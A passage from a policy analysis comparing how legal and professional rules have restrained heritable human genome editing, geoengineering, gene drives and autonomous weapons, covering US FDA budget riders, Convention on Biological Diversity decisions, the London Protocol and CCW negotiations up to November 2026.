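The United States blocks clinical trials of heritable genome editing through an unusual clause in the annual budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Normally, a company that wants to test a new treatment on people applies to the agency and may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. Since December 2015, Congress has forbidden the FDA to spend money acknowledging any application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic modification. The law treats such an application as never received,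 so the 30 days never begin and no trial can legally start.

The clause lapses with each budget unless Congress renews it, and in 2019 a House subcommittee left it out before the full committee restored it. While in force, it prevents the FDA from examining any evidence, so the agency cannot tell companies what proof of safety it would require. It also blocks mitochondrial donation as well as editing. In 2015, shortly before Congress adopted the clause, a doctor from New York went to Mexico to transfer an embryo he had made by a form of mitochondrial donation, and a boy was born the following April. Private laboratories may still edit embryos if nobody implants them.

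### Base editing and two companies

Standard CRISPR editing cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break, which often goes badly in embryos. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University tried to correct a mutation that causes blindness, and in about half the cases the embryos lost long stretches of DNA or an entire chromosome. Base editing avoids most of this damage by chemically changing a single DNA letter without cutting both strands.

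On 1 June 2026 Egli and his colleagues published a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, reporting that they had used base editing on early human embryos. They changed PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and the HBG genes, which control a form of haemoglobin that could protect against sickle cell disease. Brown, in *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies*, a column in a libertarian magazine that welcomes the technology, reports that the method avoided the earlier damage. She calls it the first use of base editing in embryos, but Chinese teams had tried it in 2017, and the advance is in precision. Many embryos were still mosaics, in which only some cells carried the edit, and Egli said nobody was proposing to use the method in clinics soon.

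Disabling PCSK9 would lower the risk of heart disease in almost anyone, including people with no faulty gene to repair. The Oviedo committee defines prevention as avoiding a recognised disease, which would probably cover this use. Only the convention's ban on modifying descendants' genomes would then prohibit it.

Two American companies want to go further than academic laboratories. Cathy Tie's Origin Genomics, in New York, takes stem cells from donated embryos that carry inherited diseases and tests which editing tools can correct them. According to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (September 2026), Tie promises independent oversight and hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban on FDA review and convince regulators abroad. She was personally involved with He Jiankui after his release from prison, but says he has no part in the company.

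Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million. Its chief executive, Lucas Harrington, said it would use the money to study whether heritable editing can be made safe, and would not try to start a pregnancy before it had the answer. The Wall Street Journal reported soon afterwards that the company had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries where Baylis's group found exceptions to the prohibition. By the end of September 2026, neither company had announced an attempt to create a baby.

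Critics doubt both the companies' stated motive and the need for their technology. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that such companies are really in the business of improving babies. Schennach argues that hardly any couples need the technology, because those at risk can usually test their embryos and implant an unaffected one. When one parent has a single copy of a dominant disease gene, on average half the embryos will not inherit it.

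That is true, but embryo testing works only if a couple can produce enough embryos. Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who invested in Origin and donated three embryos to it, have been through repeated fertility treatment to avoid passing on a mutation that leads to colon cancer. They obtained one unaffected embryo and lost the pregnancy. Editing might have let them use the other three. There are many more such couples than Schennach allows, but still far fewer than the hundreds of millions of patients Tie mentions. Most of those patients' parents could rely on testing or did not know they carried the disease gene.

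### What each kind of rule has stopped

No edited baby appears to have been born in a country bound by Oviedo. This owes little to the treaty, because several of its parties had national bans before they joined and nobody there seems to have tried. The treaty has made those bans harder to loosen. After He's experiment, scientific bodies moved towards setting conditions for use, while the parties to Oviedo reviewed their rule and kept it. The main exception is the Greek birth, which involved a technique that the drafters had not considered.

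National law did not prevent He's experiment, because he forged the approval that was supposed to protect patients, but it did punish him, and others noticed. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to implant edited embryos, first to protect children from HIV and later to prevent inherited deafness. Russia is outside the convention, but Rebrikov said he would seek official permission, and the health ministry called such work premature. He does not appear to have gone ahead. The ministry cited WHO's position, so in this case a professional norm was effective because a government applied it.

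Without government backing, the norms have restrained only people who cared about their standing among other scientists. Leading journals rejected He Jiankui's paper, but by then the girls had been born. He had expected to be admired, and compared himself to Robert Edwards, the British scientist whom many people condemned for his work on test-tube babies before he won a Nobel Prize.

Better technology will also put more pressure on the norms than on the treaty. Every summit statement since 2015 has given the lack of proven safety as a reason to wait, and that reason would disappear if base editing became reliable. Article 13 does not depend on safety, so it would still apply in 31 states. It would not stop patients from those states from having their embryos edited abroad, and the convention does not oblige a government to punish citizens who do.

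## Geoengineering and gene drives: decisions under the biodiversity convention

The Oviedo Convention is binding but has only 31 parties. The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), the main treaty on conserving species and ecosystems, has 196 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026*, 2026). Since 2000 its parties have adopted restrictions on four technologies that were not in wide use: sterile seeds, ocean fertilisation, geoengineering and gene drives. The CBD's decisions are not legally binding (Carbon Brief, *COP15*), but campaigners call some of these restrictions moratoria, and a few governments have treated them as such.

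### Cooling the climate and spreading a gene

Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate to counter global warming. Some methods would reflect sunlight. In the best-studied proposal, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, in the stratosphere, where it would form tiny droplets that scatter some sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991, and the world cooled by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. The droplets fall out within a couple of years, so the aircraft would have to keep flying. If the flights stopped suddenly, the warming would return quickly.

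Other methods would take carbon dioxide out of the air. One is to add iron to parts of the ocean where microscopic plants grow slowly because the water contains too little of it. The iron makes the plants multiply and absorb carbon dioxide, and some of that carbon sinks when they die. Ecologists worry that large blooms would use up oxygen in deep water or take nutrients from fisheries elsewhere.

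A gene drive raises the odds that offspring inherit a particular gene. Animals carry two copies of most genes and pass on one at random, so an altered gene on one chromosome normally reaches half the offspring. A modern gene drive carries the instructions for CRISPR, the cutting tool that He Jiankui used. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, CRISPR cuts the matching place on the other chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive across, so almost all the offspring inherit it.

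Suppose a drive is present in 1 percent of the copies of a gene in a mosquito population, every cut leads to the drive being copied, the insects mate at random, and the drive does them no harm. An insect can pass on a drive-free copy only if it inherited two of them, so the drive-free share is squared in each generation. It falls from 99 percent to 98, then 96, then 92, and is below 8 percent after eight generations, which take mosquitoes less than a year.

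Scientists hope to use gene drives to make malaria mosquitoes infertile or unable to carry the parasite. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London reported that a drive targeting a gene for female development spread to every mosquito in caged populations within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations then collapsed. A drive released in the wild could cross borders by itself, and nobody has a proven way to recall one.

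### What the parties can decide

The CBD is a binding treaty, but its duties are general. Article 3 makes states responsible for ensuring that activities they control do not damage the environment of other states. Article 14 requires them, "as far as possible and as appropriate", to assess projects that could seriously harm biodiversity. The parties normally meet every two years and adopt decisions on how they want these duties applied.

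The parties have never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance, so they decide by consensus. A single government can therefore block either a restriction or its repeal. The United States, which never ratified the convention, can speak at meetings as an observer but does not take part in the decisions. Some decisions also address "other governments", which mainly means the United States.

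A government can put a decision's wording into its own law or cite it when refusing a permit, and campaigners can hold the government to it.

### Sterile seeds and ocean fertilisation

In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton-seed company, obtained a patent on a way to engineer crops whose seeds would not germinate. Farmers who replanted saved seed would have had to buy new seed instead. Campaigners called it Terminator technology. In October 1999 Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised not to sell sterile seeds.

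In Nairobi in May 2000, the CBD's parties recommended that governments not approve such seeds for field testing "until appropriate scientific data can justify such testing". For commercial use they set a stricter standard, requiring open assessments of the effects on ecology, farmers' livelihoods and food security. The decision was only a recommendation, but it made no exception for small trials.

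Nobody has ever sold sterile seeds of this kind. Monsanto made its promise before the decision, so the decision cannot explain it. The decision probably helped keep the seeds off the market later, when the company had less bad publicity to fear. In 2006 Australia, Canada and New Zealand supported replacing the blanket recommendation with case-by-case approval, but the parties reaffirmed the original text after farmers protested. India and Brazil also prohibited the seeds in national law.

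The parties addressed ocean fertilisation in Bonn in 2008. Planktos, a Californian company, had planned to spread iron near the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits for it, but had run out of money that winter. The parties "requested" members and "urged" other governments to prevent ocean fertilisation until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and a "global, transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanism". They exempted small scientific studies "within coastal waters", provided that nobody sold carbon credits from them.

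The coastal limit made little sense scientifically, since the waters that lack iron are mostly far from land. A group of oceanographers advising UNESCO called it arbitrary and counterproductive. This restriction has the firmest wording of the four, because the parties directly asked governments to "ensure" a result and set two conditions for lifting it.

### Decision X/33 and the small-scale exception

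In October 2010, in Nagoya, the parties extended the approach to all geoengineering that might affect biodiversity. Under paragraph 8(w) of decision X/33, governments should ensure that no such activity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and they have considered the environmental, social, economic and cultural risks. The reason for restraint is "the absence of science based, global, transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanisms". *Conference Of the Parties #17 of the Convention On Biological Diversity* (Roguski, 2026), a campaigner's blog post, quotes the paragraph in full.

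The paragraph exempts small scientific studies in "a controlled setting" that are necessary to collect specific data and have gone through a thorough assessment. Unlike the 2008 exception, this one does not mention coastal waters or carbon credits.

"A controlled setting" could mean a laboratory, which would put every open-air test under the restriction, or an outdoor experiment in which the scientists control what they release. The second reading fits the rest of the sentence better, because the parties required the studies to comply with Article 3, on harm to other states, and to undergo an assessment of their environmental effects. Neither requirement would have much purpose for laboratory work.

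The definition of geoengineering is also uncertain. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, the parties adopted a working definition "until a more precise definition can be developed". It covers technologies that deliberately reduce sunlight or increase the storage of carbon from the atmosphere on a large scale. Read literally, this could include planting enough trees. Someone who releases a few grams of sulphur could also argue that the release is too small to count as geoengineering, although that reading would make the exception for small studies nearly redundant.

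### De facto moratorium or invitation?

Advocates treat the 2010 text as a moratorium because it has no end date. The restriction lasts until someone has justified the technology scientifically and weighed its risks, and the parties cited the lack of global regulation as the reason for it. States have made no progress on such regulation, and at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019 and 2024 they could not even agree to commission an expert assessment of solar geoengineering. On this reading, the pause is indefinite because nobody is working to meet the condition for ending it. EnviroNews Nigeria's *COP16* uses the usual phrase, "de facto moratorium".

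Lawyers who reject this reading point to the opening of paragraph 8, where the parties only "invite" governments, "according to national circumstances and priorities", to "consider the guidance below". The word "ensure" in subparagraph (w) is part of that guidance, so in their view a government could consider it, approve a large experiment anyway, and still comply with the decision. A 2016 list of false claims about solar geoengineering, by the legal scholar Jesse Reynolds and two co-authors, includes the claim that there is an international prohibition on outdoor research. The legal study that the CBD's own secretariat published in 2012 also treated the decision as non-binding.

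In a 2014 case about Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice said that recommendations adopted by consensus may be relevant to interpreting a treaty. A court could therefore use the 2010 decision to decide what precautions Article 14 requires before a geoengineering project. But Article 14 binds governments only "as far as possible and as appropriate," and the 2010 decision only invites states to consider its guidance, so it is weak evidence that they agreed on what a binding rule means.

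The lawyers are right that the 2010 text is not a legally binding moratorium, and the term "de facto" more or less implies this. The parties have never used the word "moratorium" in these paragraphs, but they have reaffirmed the text several times. In 2012 they added that existing international law was an incomplete basis for regulating geoengineering. In 2016 they reaffirmed the text again and noted that very few governments had reported what they were doing to implement it. *UN Convention on Biological Diversity reaffirms its moratorium on climate-related geoengineering*, by the campaign group ETC, describes the 2016 reaffirmation.

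The parties most recently reaffirmed the decision at their sixteenth conference, in Cali, Colombia, in 2024. According to Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign website, Pacific island states pressed for this because outdoor experiments were increasing. The parties "urged" members to ensure implementation, which ETC Group (2024) welcomed as going further than the original. It does go further, but members are still being urged to implement paragraph 8(w), which is itself worded as an invitation. Hassan (2024), who followed the talks for a group that promotes public deliberation on solar geoengineering, wrote more cautiously in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity* that the conference had reaffirmed "previous decisions". The parties also again invited governments to report what they had done.

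### Gene drives in 2018

The parties considered gene drives under synthetic biology, a broad heading for new kinds of genetic engineering. More than 160 campaign groups asked for a moratorium in 2016 but did not get one. The parties took up the question again at Sharm El-Sheikh, Egypt, in November 2018, when a draft still included a proposal that governments refrain from releases.

Many African governments opposed that proposal. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, and an African Union panel had recommended investing in gene drives that year. The final text "calls upon" governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider releasing gene-drive organisms, even for experiments, only when:

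- they have carried out sound risk assessments, case by case;
- they have measures in place to avoid or reduce harm, "as appropriate";
- "where appropriate", they have sought or obtained the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities that a release could affect.

Campaigners and gene-drive researchers both welcomed this decision. Unlike the 2010 decision, it sets conditions that a single government can meet by itself, without waiting for a global mechanism, so it works as a set of instructions for approving a release. The third condition is the weak point, because a drive could spread into a neighbouring country, and the parties did not say whether people there must also consent or who would ask them.

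Gene-drive organisms also fall under the Cartagena Protocol, a binding agreement under the CBD that covers genetically modified organisms crossing borders. It requires risk assessments, and it requires parties to notify neighbouring countries if a release could spread to them. In 2024 the protocol's parties welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. The United States has not joined the protocol either.

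### The Yerevan meeting

The seventeenth conference met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. At preparatory talks a year earlier, delegates left much of the text on climate change and the risks of modified organisms in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. Third World Network, a development campaign group, called the amount of bracketed text "somewhat unprecedented" for a preparatory body. Delegates made more progress on synthetic biology. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties recognise the world is not on track to achieve biodiversity targets* (2026), the secretariat reported widespread consensus on the subject after a meeting in Nairobi in the summer of 2026. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), which covers environmental negotiations, lists an action plan for synthetic biology among the recommendations. When the parties first asked for that plan in 2024, they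 wanted it to cover training, access to technology and knowledge sharing, not prohibition.

Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that the parties approved all the major texts in Yerevan and chose Quito to host the next conference in 2028. Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* lists decisions on synthetic biology, risk assessment of modified organisms and marine biodiversity. In the *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), published by Forest & Finance, environmental groups complained that the parties had postponed safeguards to keep climate measures from harming nature.

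Neither Down To Earth nor the groups' statement mentions a change to the 2010 geoengineering text. Campaigners had defended that text for 16 years and would probably have protested if the parties had withdrawn it, so it most likely still stands. The postponement of safeguards also makes a large step forward, such as a binding rule, unlikely.

### The London Protocol's binding amendment

Other negotiators were meanwhile trying to write a binding rule for the sea. The London Protocol of 1996 regulates dumping at sea, and in 2007 its parties saw that it might not cover ocean fertilisation. The protocol defines dumping as disposal, and a company that spreads iron to grow plankton can argue that it is using the iron rather than disposing of it. In 2008 the parties resolved that fertilisation should not go ahead except for legitimate scientific research, but the resolution was not binding.

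In October 2013, the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment by consensus. Governments that accept it must not allow anyone to put matter into the sea for marine geoengineering listed in a new annex, unless the annex allows a permit. The annex so far lists only ocean fertilisation, which governments may permit only as legitimate scientific research. The parties can add a new technique to the annex without rewriting the rule, which solves a problem that defeats many early bans.

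The definition of marine geoengineering covers deliberate manipulation of natural processes that could cause harm, especially harm that is "widespread, long lasting or severe". It takes that phrase almost word for word from the 1977 ban on environmental warfare, where the phrase limits what the ban covers. In the marine definition it only marks the most serious cases, so smaller harm also counts.

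The amendment is still not in force. It needs acceptance by two-thirds of the protocol's more than 50 parties, and by 2023 only six had accepted it: Britain, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. There is no sign that the others object to it. Most have no company that wants to fertilise the ocean, and accepting would require them to change their laws to stop something that is not happening. Some may also think the 2008 resolution is enough. Governments agreed on the binding text a little over a year after news of a scandal broke, but the scandal had passed by the time they had to ratify it. Even in force, the amendment would not bind the United States or Russia, which are not parties to the protocol.

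### Iron in the Pacific and the Southern Ocean

The scandal took place off western Canada in July 2012, when the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation spread about 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust, mainly iron sulphate, from a fishing boat. An indigenous village on the Haida Gwaii islands had set up the corporation and lent it about C$2.5 million, hoping that more plankton would feed more salmon and that carbon credits would repay the loan. The project's chief scientist was Russ George, who had run Planktos. Satellites recorded a large plankton bloom, but nobody established how much carbon sank.

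The release used several times more iron than any scientific experiment had, and it failed both CBD tests because it was far from the coast and partly commercial. The news broke that October, while the CBD's parties were meeting in Hyderabad. Canadian officials searched the company's offices the following year but are not known to have brought charges. Canada is a party to both treaties, but neither had stopped the ship from leaving port.

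The decision had more effect on people who depended on public money. In January 2009 the German research ship *Polarstern* was heading for the Southern Ocean, where German and Indian scientists planned to spread iron sulphate over about 300 square kilometres. Campaigners cited the 2008 decision, Germany's environment ministry objected, and the research ministry, which was funding the experiment, suspended it. The research ministry let the work proceed about two weeks later, after outside reviews found that the environmental risk was small. The plankton bloomed, but small crustaceans ate much of the bloom and little carbon sank.

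Scientists had carried out 13 ocean iron experiments of this kind since 1993, and this was the last for many years. The decisions probably contributed, since researchers now had to expect a political dispute over every voyage. A South Korean plan for another experiment never got past preparation. The poor result in 2009 also made funding harder to justify, so the CBD does not deserve all the credit. Still, of the four decisions, the one on ocean fertilisation most clearly changed what people did. The scientists worked for states that had agreed to the text and that controlled the ships and the money.

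### Balloons in the stratosphere

Opponents have also stopped several tests of solar geoengineering, though the 2010 decision was rarely the reason. In 2012 a British team cancelled a plan to spray about 150 litres of water from a balloon one kilometre up, because of a dispute over a patent application and a lack of clear rules. Harvard scientists wanted to release up to two kilograms of chalk dust about 20 kilometres up. They planned a first balloon flight from northern Sweden in 2021 that would release nothing, but the Swedish Space Corporation called it off after objections from the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. Harvard ended the project in 2024. That June the city council of Alameda, California, halted an experiment that sprayed sea-salt particles from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier.

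Private releases faced fewer obstacles. In 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, launched two balloons in Mexico without asking permission, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. He could not say whether they had reached the stratosphere. His company, Make Sunsets, was already selling "cooling credits". An airliner emits far more sulphur in a single flight, but in January 2023 Mexico's government announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering, citing the CBD moratorium. Iseman moved his launches to Nevada, where the CBD does not apply and American law mainly required him to report what he was doing.

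The 2010 text has had its greatest practical effect so far in Mexico, which treated the guidance as a rule. Other parties have read it differently. A British researcher released about 400 grams of sulphur dioxide from a balloon over England in September 2022 and was not prosecuted. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including up to five small outdoor experiments. ARIA can plausibly argue that the experiments fall under the exception for small studies.

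Private funding for geoengineering is now growing faster than the rules that govern it. Stardust Solutions, a company with Israeli founders, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particles, which it hopes to sell to governments. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a private meeting in November 2026 where researchers, advocates and funders discussed deliberate intervention in the climate. The exception for scientific studies was written with universities in mind and does not specify whether a company testing a product may use it.

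### Mosquitoes in Africa

No one is known to have released a gene-drive organism into the wild. Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College and funded largely by the Gates Foundation, has come closest. It planned to release modified mosquitoes without gene drives before releasing any with them. In July 2019 it released more than 6,000 sterile males in Bana, a village in Burkina Faso, with the approval of the national biosafety agency and the agreement of the villagers. Because the males could not reproduce, their genes disappeared when they died.

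In August 2025 Target Malaria released a second strain of mosquito in Burkina Faso, also without a gene drive. Within two weeks the country's military government ordered the project to stop all its work and destroy its samples, after a campaign by local groups that distrusted a foreign-funded project. Research continues elsewhere. In December 2025 scientists in Tanzania, working with Imperial College, reported that mosquitoes they had engineered in a secure laboratory blocked malaria parasites taken from local patients and could carry a drive.

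The 2018 decision probably did not prevent any release, because nobody had a gene drive ready for the field. Target Malaria had adopted its step-by-step plan before 2018, and the order in Burkina Faso had more to do with national politics than with the CBD. The decision has probably affected how a first release would happen. It gave African regulators a list of things to demand and made consent from nearby communities hard for a developer to skip. It would protect neighbouring countries much less, since a government that judged all three conditions met could authorise a drive that then spread across its borders.

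## Autonomous weapons: an attempt to repeat the laser ban

In 2013 Human Rights Watch and its allies set out to ban autonomous weapons through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which the Red Cross and Sweden had used to ban blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, thirteen years after first taking up the subject, the CCW's members agreed to spend two more years on an instrument that may or may not be binding.

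### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Once a soldier switches it on, its sensors search for anything that matches a stored description of a target, and it attacks when it finds a match. The operator may not know precisely what it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish channel Anews explains. Some of these weapons need no AI. Israel's Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. AI lets a weapon recognise many more kinds of target, but it can also make the weapon harder to predict.

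A drone that a pilot steers and fires by remote control is not autonomous. Many of the AI drones in Ukraine fall between remote control and full autonomy. The pilot picks out a vehicle on a screen, and software then guides the drone over the last stretch, so jamming the radio link no longer stops it. Most definitions would exclude this drone because a person chose the target, but similar software could also choose the target. Blanchard points out in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that states have still not fully agreed on a definition.

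### Thirteen years in Geneva

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, began work in London in April 2013 and, according to the national security site Lawfare, called for a preemptive ban. The CCW had already produced the laser protocol, and its members included the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons. A rule adopted there would have their consent, but any of them could block it.

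The members agreed that November to discuss the subject. They had held three informal meetings of experts by the time *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016) appeared, and more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter warning of an arms race. A formal expert group first met in November 2017, and two years later the members adopted eleven guiding principles that the group had drafted. These affirmed that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles did not prohibit anything or settle how much control a person must have.

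The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, also ended without agreement on binding rules (Klare 2022, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*). Amnesty International UK blamed opposition from Russia and the United States.

Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In July 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. That December the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a year later it adopted another by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In 2025 the discussions expanded from Geneva to New York (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026).

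The Geneva talks continued under a 2023 mandate in which the CCW's members told the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so states did not have to agree that the result would be a treaty. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the Dutch chair's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

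The expert group adopted its elements by consensus in September 2026, but only after American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending them. The delegates removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat as saying in 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control, but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different".

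### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it open treaty negotiations. Their plan called for 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, but it named no specific prohibitions (Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

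Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant CCW committee, proposed a slower version, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The text did not require the instrument to be binding, which probably helped it win 92 percent of the vote, counting abstentions.

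Russia blocked the agenda on the conference's first day, and most of the bargaining then took place behind closed doors. A clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces what happened to the proposal:

| Date | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiations to produce a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
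| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as a substitute for "protocol" |
| Friday, afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", mainly to "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
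| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold is a partisan observer, but other accounts support the main point. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

Under the final mandate, the expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it will recommend a legal form for the instrument, possibly a binding protocol. The members must then decide, again by consensus.

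### Who resisted, and how hard

About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an AFP report. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, based on the Guardian's reporting, adds South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany to the governments that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also lists European and NATO countries among those willing to support a protocol, so the positions of Britain, France and Germany are less certain. Ukraine, China and Iran also expressed support or openness.

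Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately stalled and acted in bad faith, while the Americans looked for a text that everyone could accept. Løvold holds the two countries jointly responsible. Both accounts could be true, because the United States had no need to block a proposal that Russia was already blocking. The United States had voted against the First Committee's resolution three weeks earlier, so its conciliatory approach in Geneva is not good evidence that it would have accepted treaty negotiations.

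Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. She conceded that others might see the glass as half empty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (Anews), and Stop Killer Robots called the agreed mandate "watered-down".

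Nakamitsu's view is defensible from the wording of the mandate, because the expert group previously had to formulate "elements" and now has to produce an instrument by a fixed date. But nothing in the mandate makes agreement in 2028 more likely than it was in 2026.

### What the consensus rule did

Unlike in most negotiations, a majority in Geneva could not outvote a minority, so supporters of a treaty could only offer concessions. They had good reason to keep offering them, because the expert group's mandate was ending and a failed conference would have left the group without instructions for 2027. Russia could therefore refuse one text after another, and each new text was weaker than the last.

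A ban is possible under the consensus rule, since the laser protocol passed once the Pentagon had dropped its opposition. On autonomous weapons, the United States has moved the other way, voting for the General Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2024 and against those in 2025 and 2026. Consensus works when every important military power wants a restriction or does not much mind it, and few weapons meet that condition. The CCW's members last adopted a new protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions.

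### Negotiating somewhere else

World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* points out that the governments campaigning to ban landmines and cluster munitions left the CCW after one failed attempt in each case, whereas the campaign against autonomous weapons had stayed for two review cycles by 2021. It has now stayed for a third.

In October 1996 Canada invited willing states to write a landmine treaty, and they signed it 14 months later. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in 2007, and governments adopted a text after 15 months. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch cited that 15-month figure in Geneva when she rejected an American suggestion to spend five years on the mandate. No state had a veto in either process. At the landmine talks the United States asked for an exception for Korea, did not get it, and did not join the treaty.

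The drawback is that the countries with the most weapons do not join. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel belong to neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's. By early 2026 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had left the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia and the United States ignored would change little on the battlefield in Ukraine. It could still bind many of the countries that buy such weapons, and a ban on transfers would shrink the market for them.

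The General Assembly offers a middle course, and Stop Killer Robots named it as an alternative forum before the conference. States used it this way in 2013. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty that March at a conference that worked by consensus, so its sponsors took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty would have no finished text to take to the Assembly, and some of the 163 states that voted for "an instrument" in October would probably oppose a binding one. But the Assembly could begin negotiations by majority vote. No government appears to have convened such talks by late November 2026.

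### Why the laser strategy may not transfer

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer predicted much of this trouble in a 2020 article. They compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers and landmines, and concluded that it was copying earlier successes even though its case was different. They argue that autonomous weapons cannot be banned as a category, so states should instead require meaningful human control over the critical steps in choosing and attacking a target (IFSH's *How (not) to stop the killer robots*).

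Unlike a blinding laser, which is a particular device with a particular purpose, autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a ship's gun or a tank, often by changing the software. Armies also value autonomy for many uses, whereas no army depended on blinding people in the same way. An autonomous drone can keep fighting after it loses its radio link, replace scarce soldiers, and cost little enough to throw away.

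Campaigners' favourite argument against autonomous weapons is that machines cannot tell a soldier from a child, which campaigners against landmines also said about mines. Rosert and Sauer warn in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that this implies the weapons become acceptable once they can make the distinction. Landmines were never going to get better at this, but image recognition does. They would rather base the case on human dignity, arguing that a machine should not decide to kill a person however accurately it aims.

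Campaigners have since adopted much of this advice. Stop Killer Robots now asks states to prohibit only autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. This largely addresses the complaint about banning a category.

It has not removed the opposition, though. The human check on targets that American and Russian delegates cut in September was the kind of rule that Rosert and Sauer recommend. So the design of the ban explains less of the deadlock than their article might suggest, but their points about military value and the choice of forum have held up well. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* calls regulation difficult within the CCW but still "imperative and feasible".

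Blanchard, who works at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, thinks that a "ban or bust" mentality leads people to overlook other options, such as political declarations or guidance on how existing law applies. He argues that governments may agree on more than their public positions suggest, but admits that the variety of views could also make agreement harder. Such guidance would suit the new mandate, and Russia might accept it. The risk is that nothing stronger would follow, since states that prefer voluntary rules could say that the work was finished.

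### Is a ban still preemptive?

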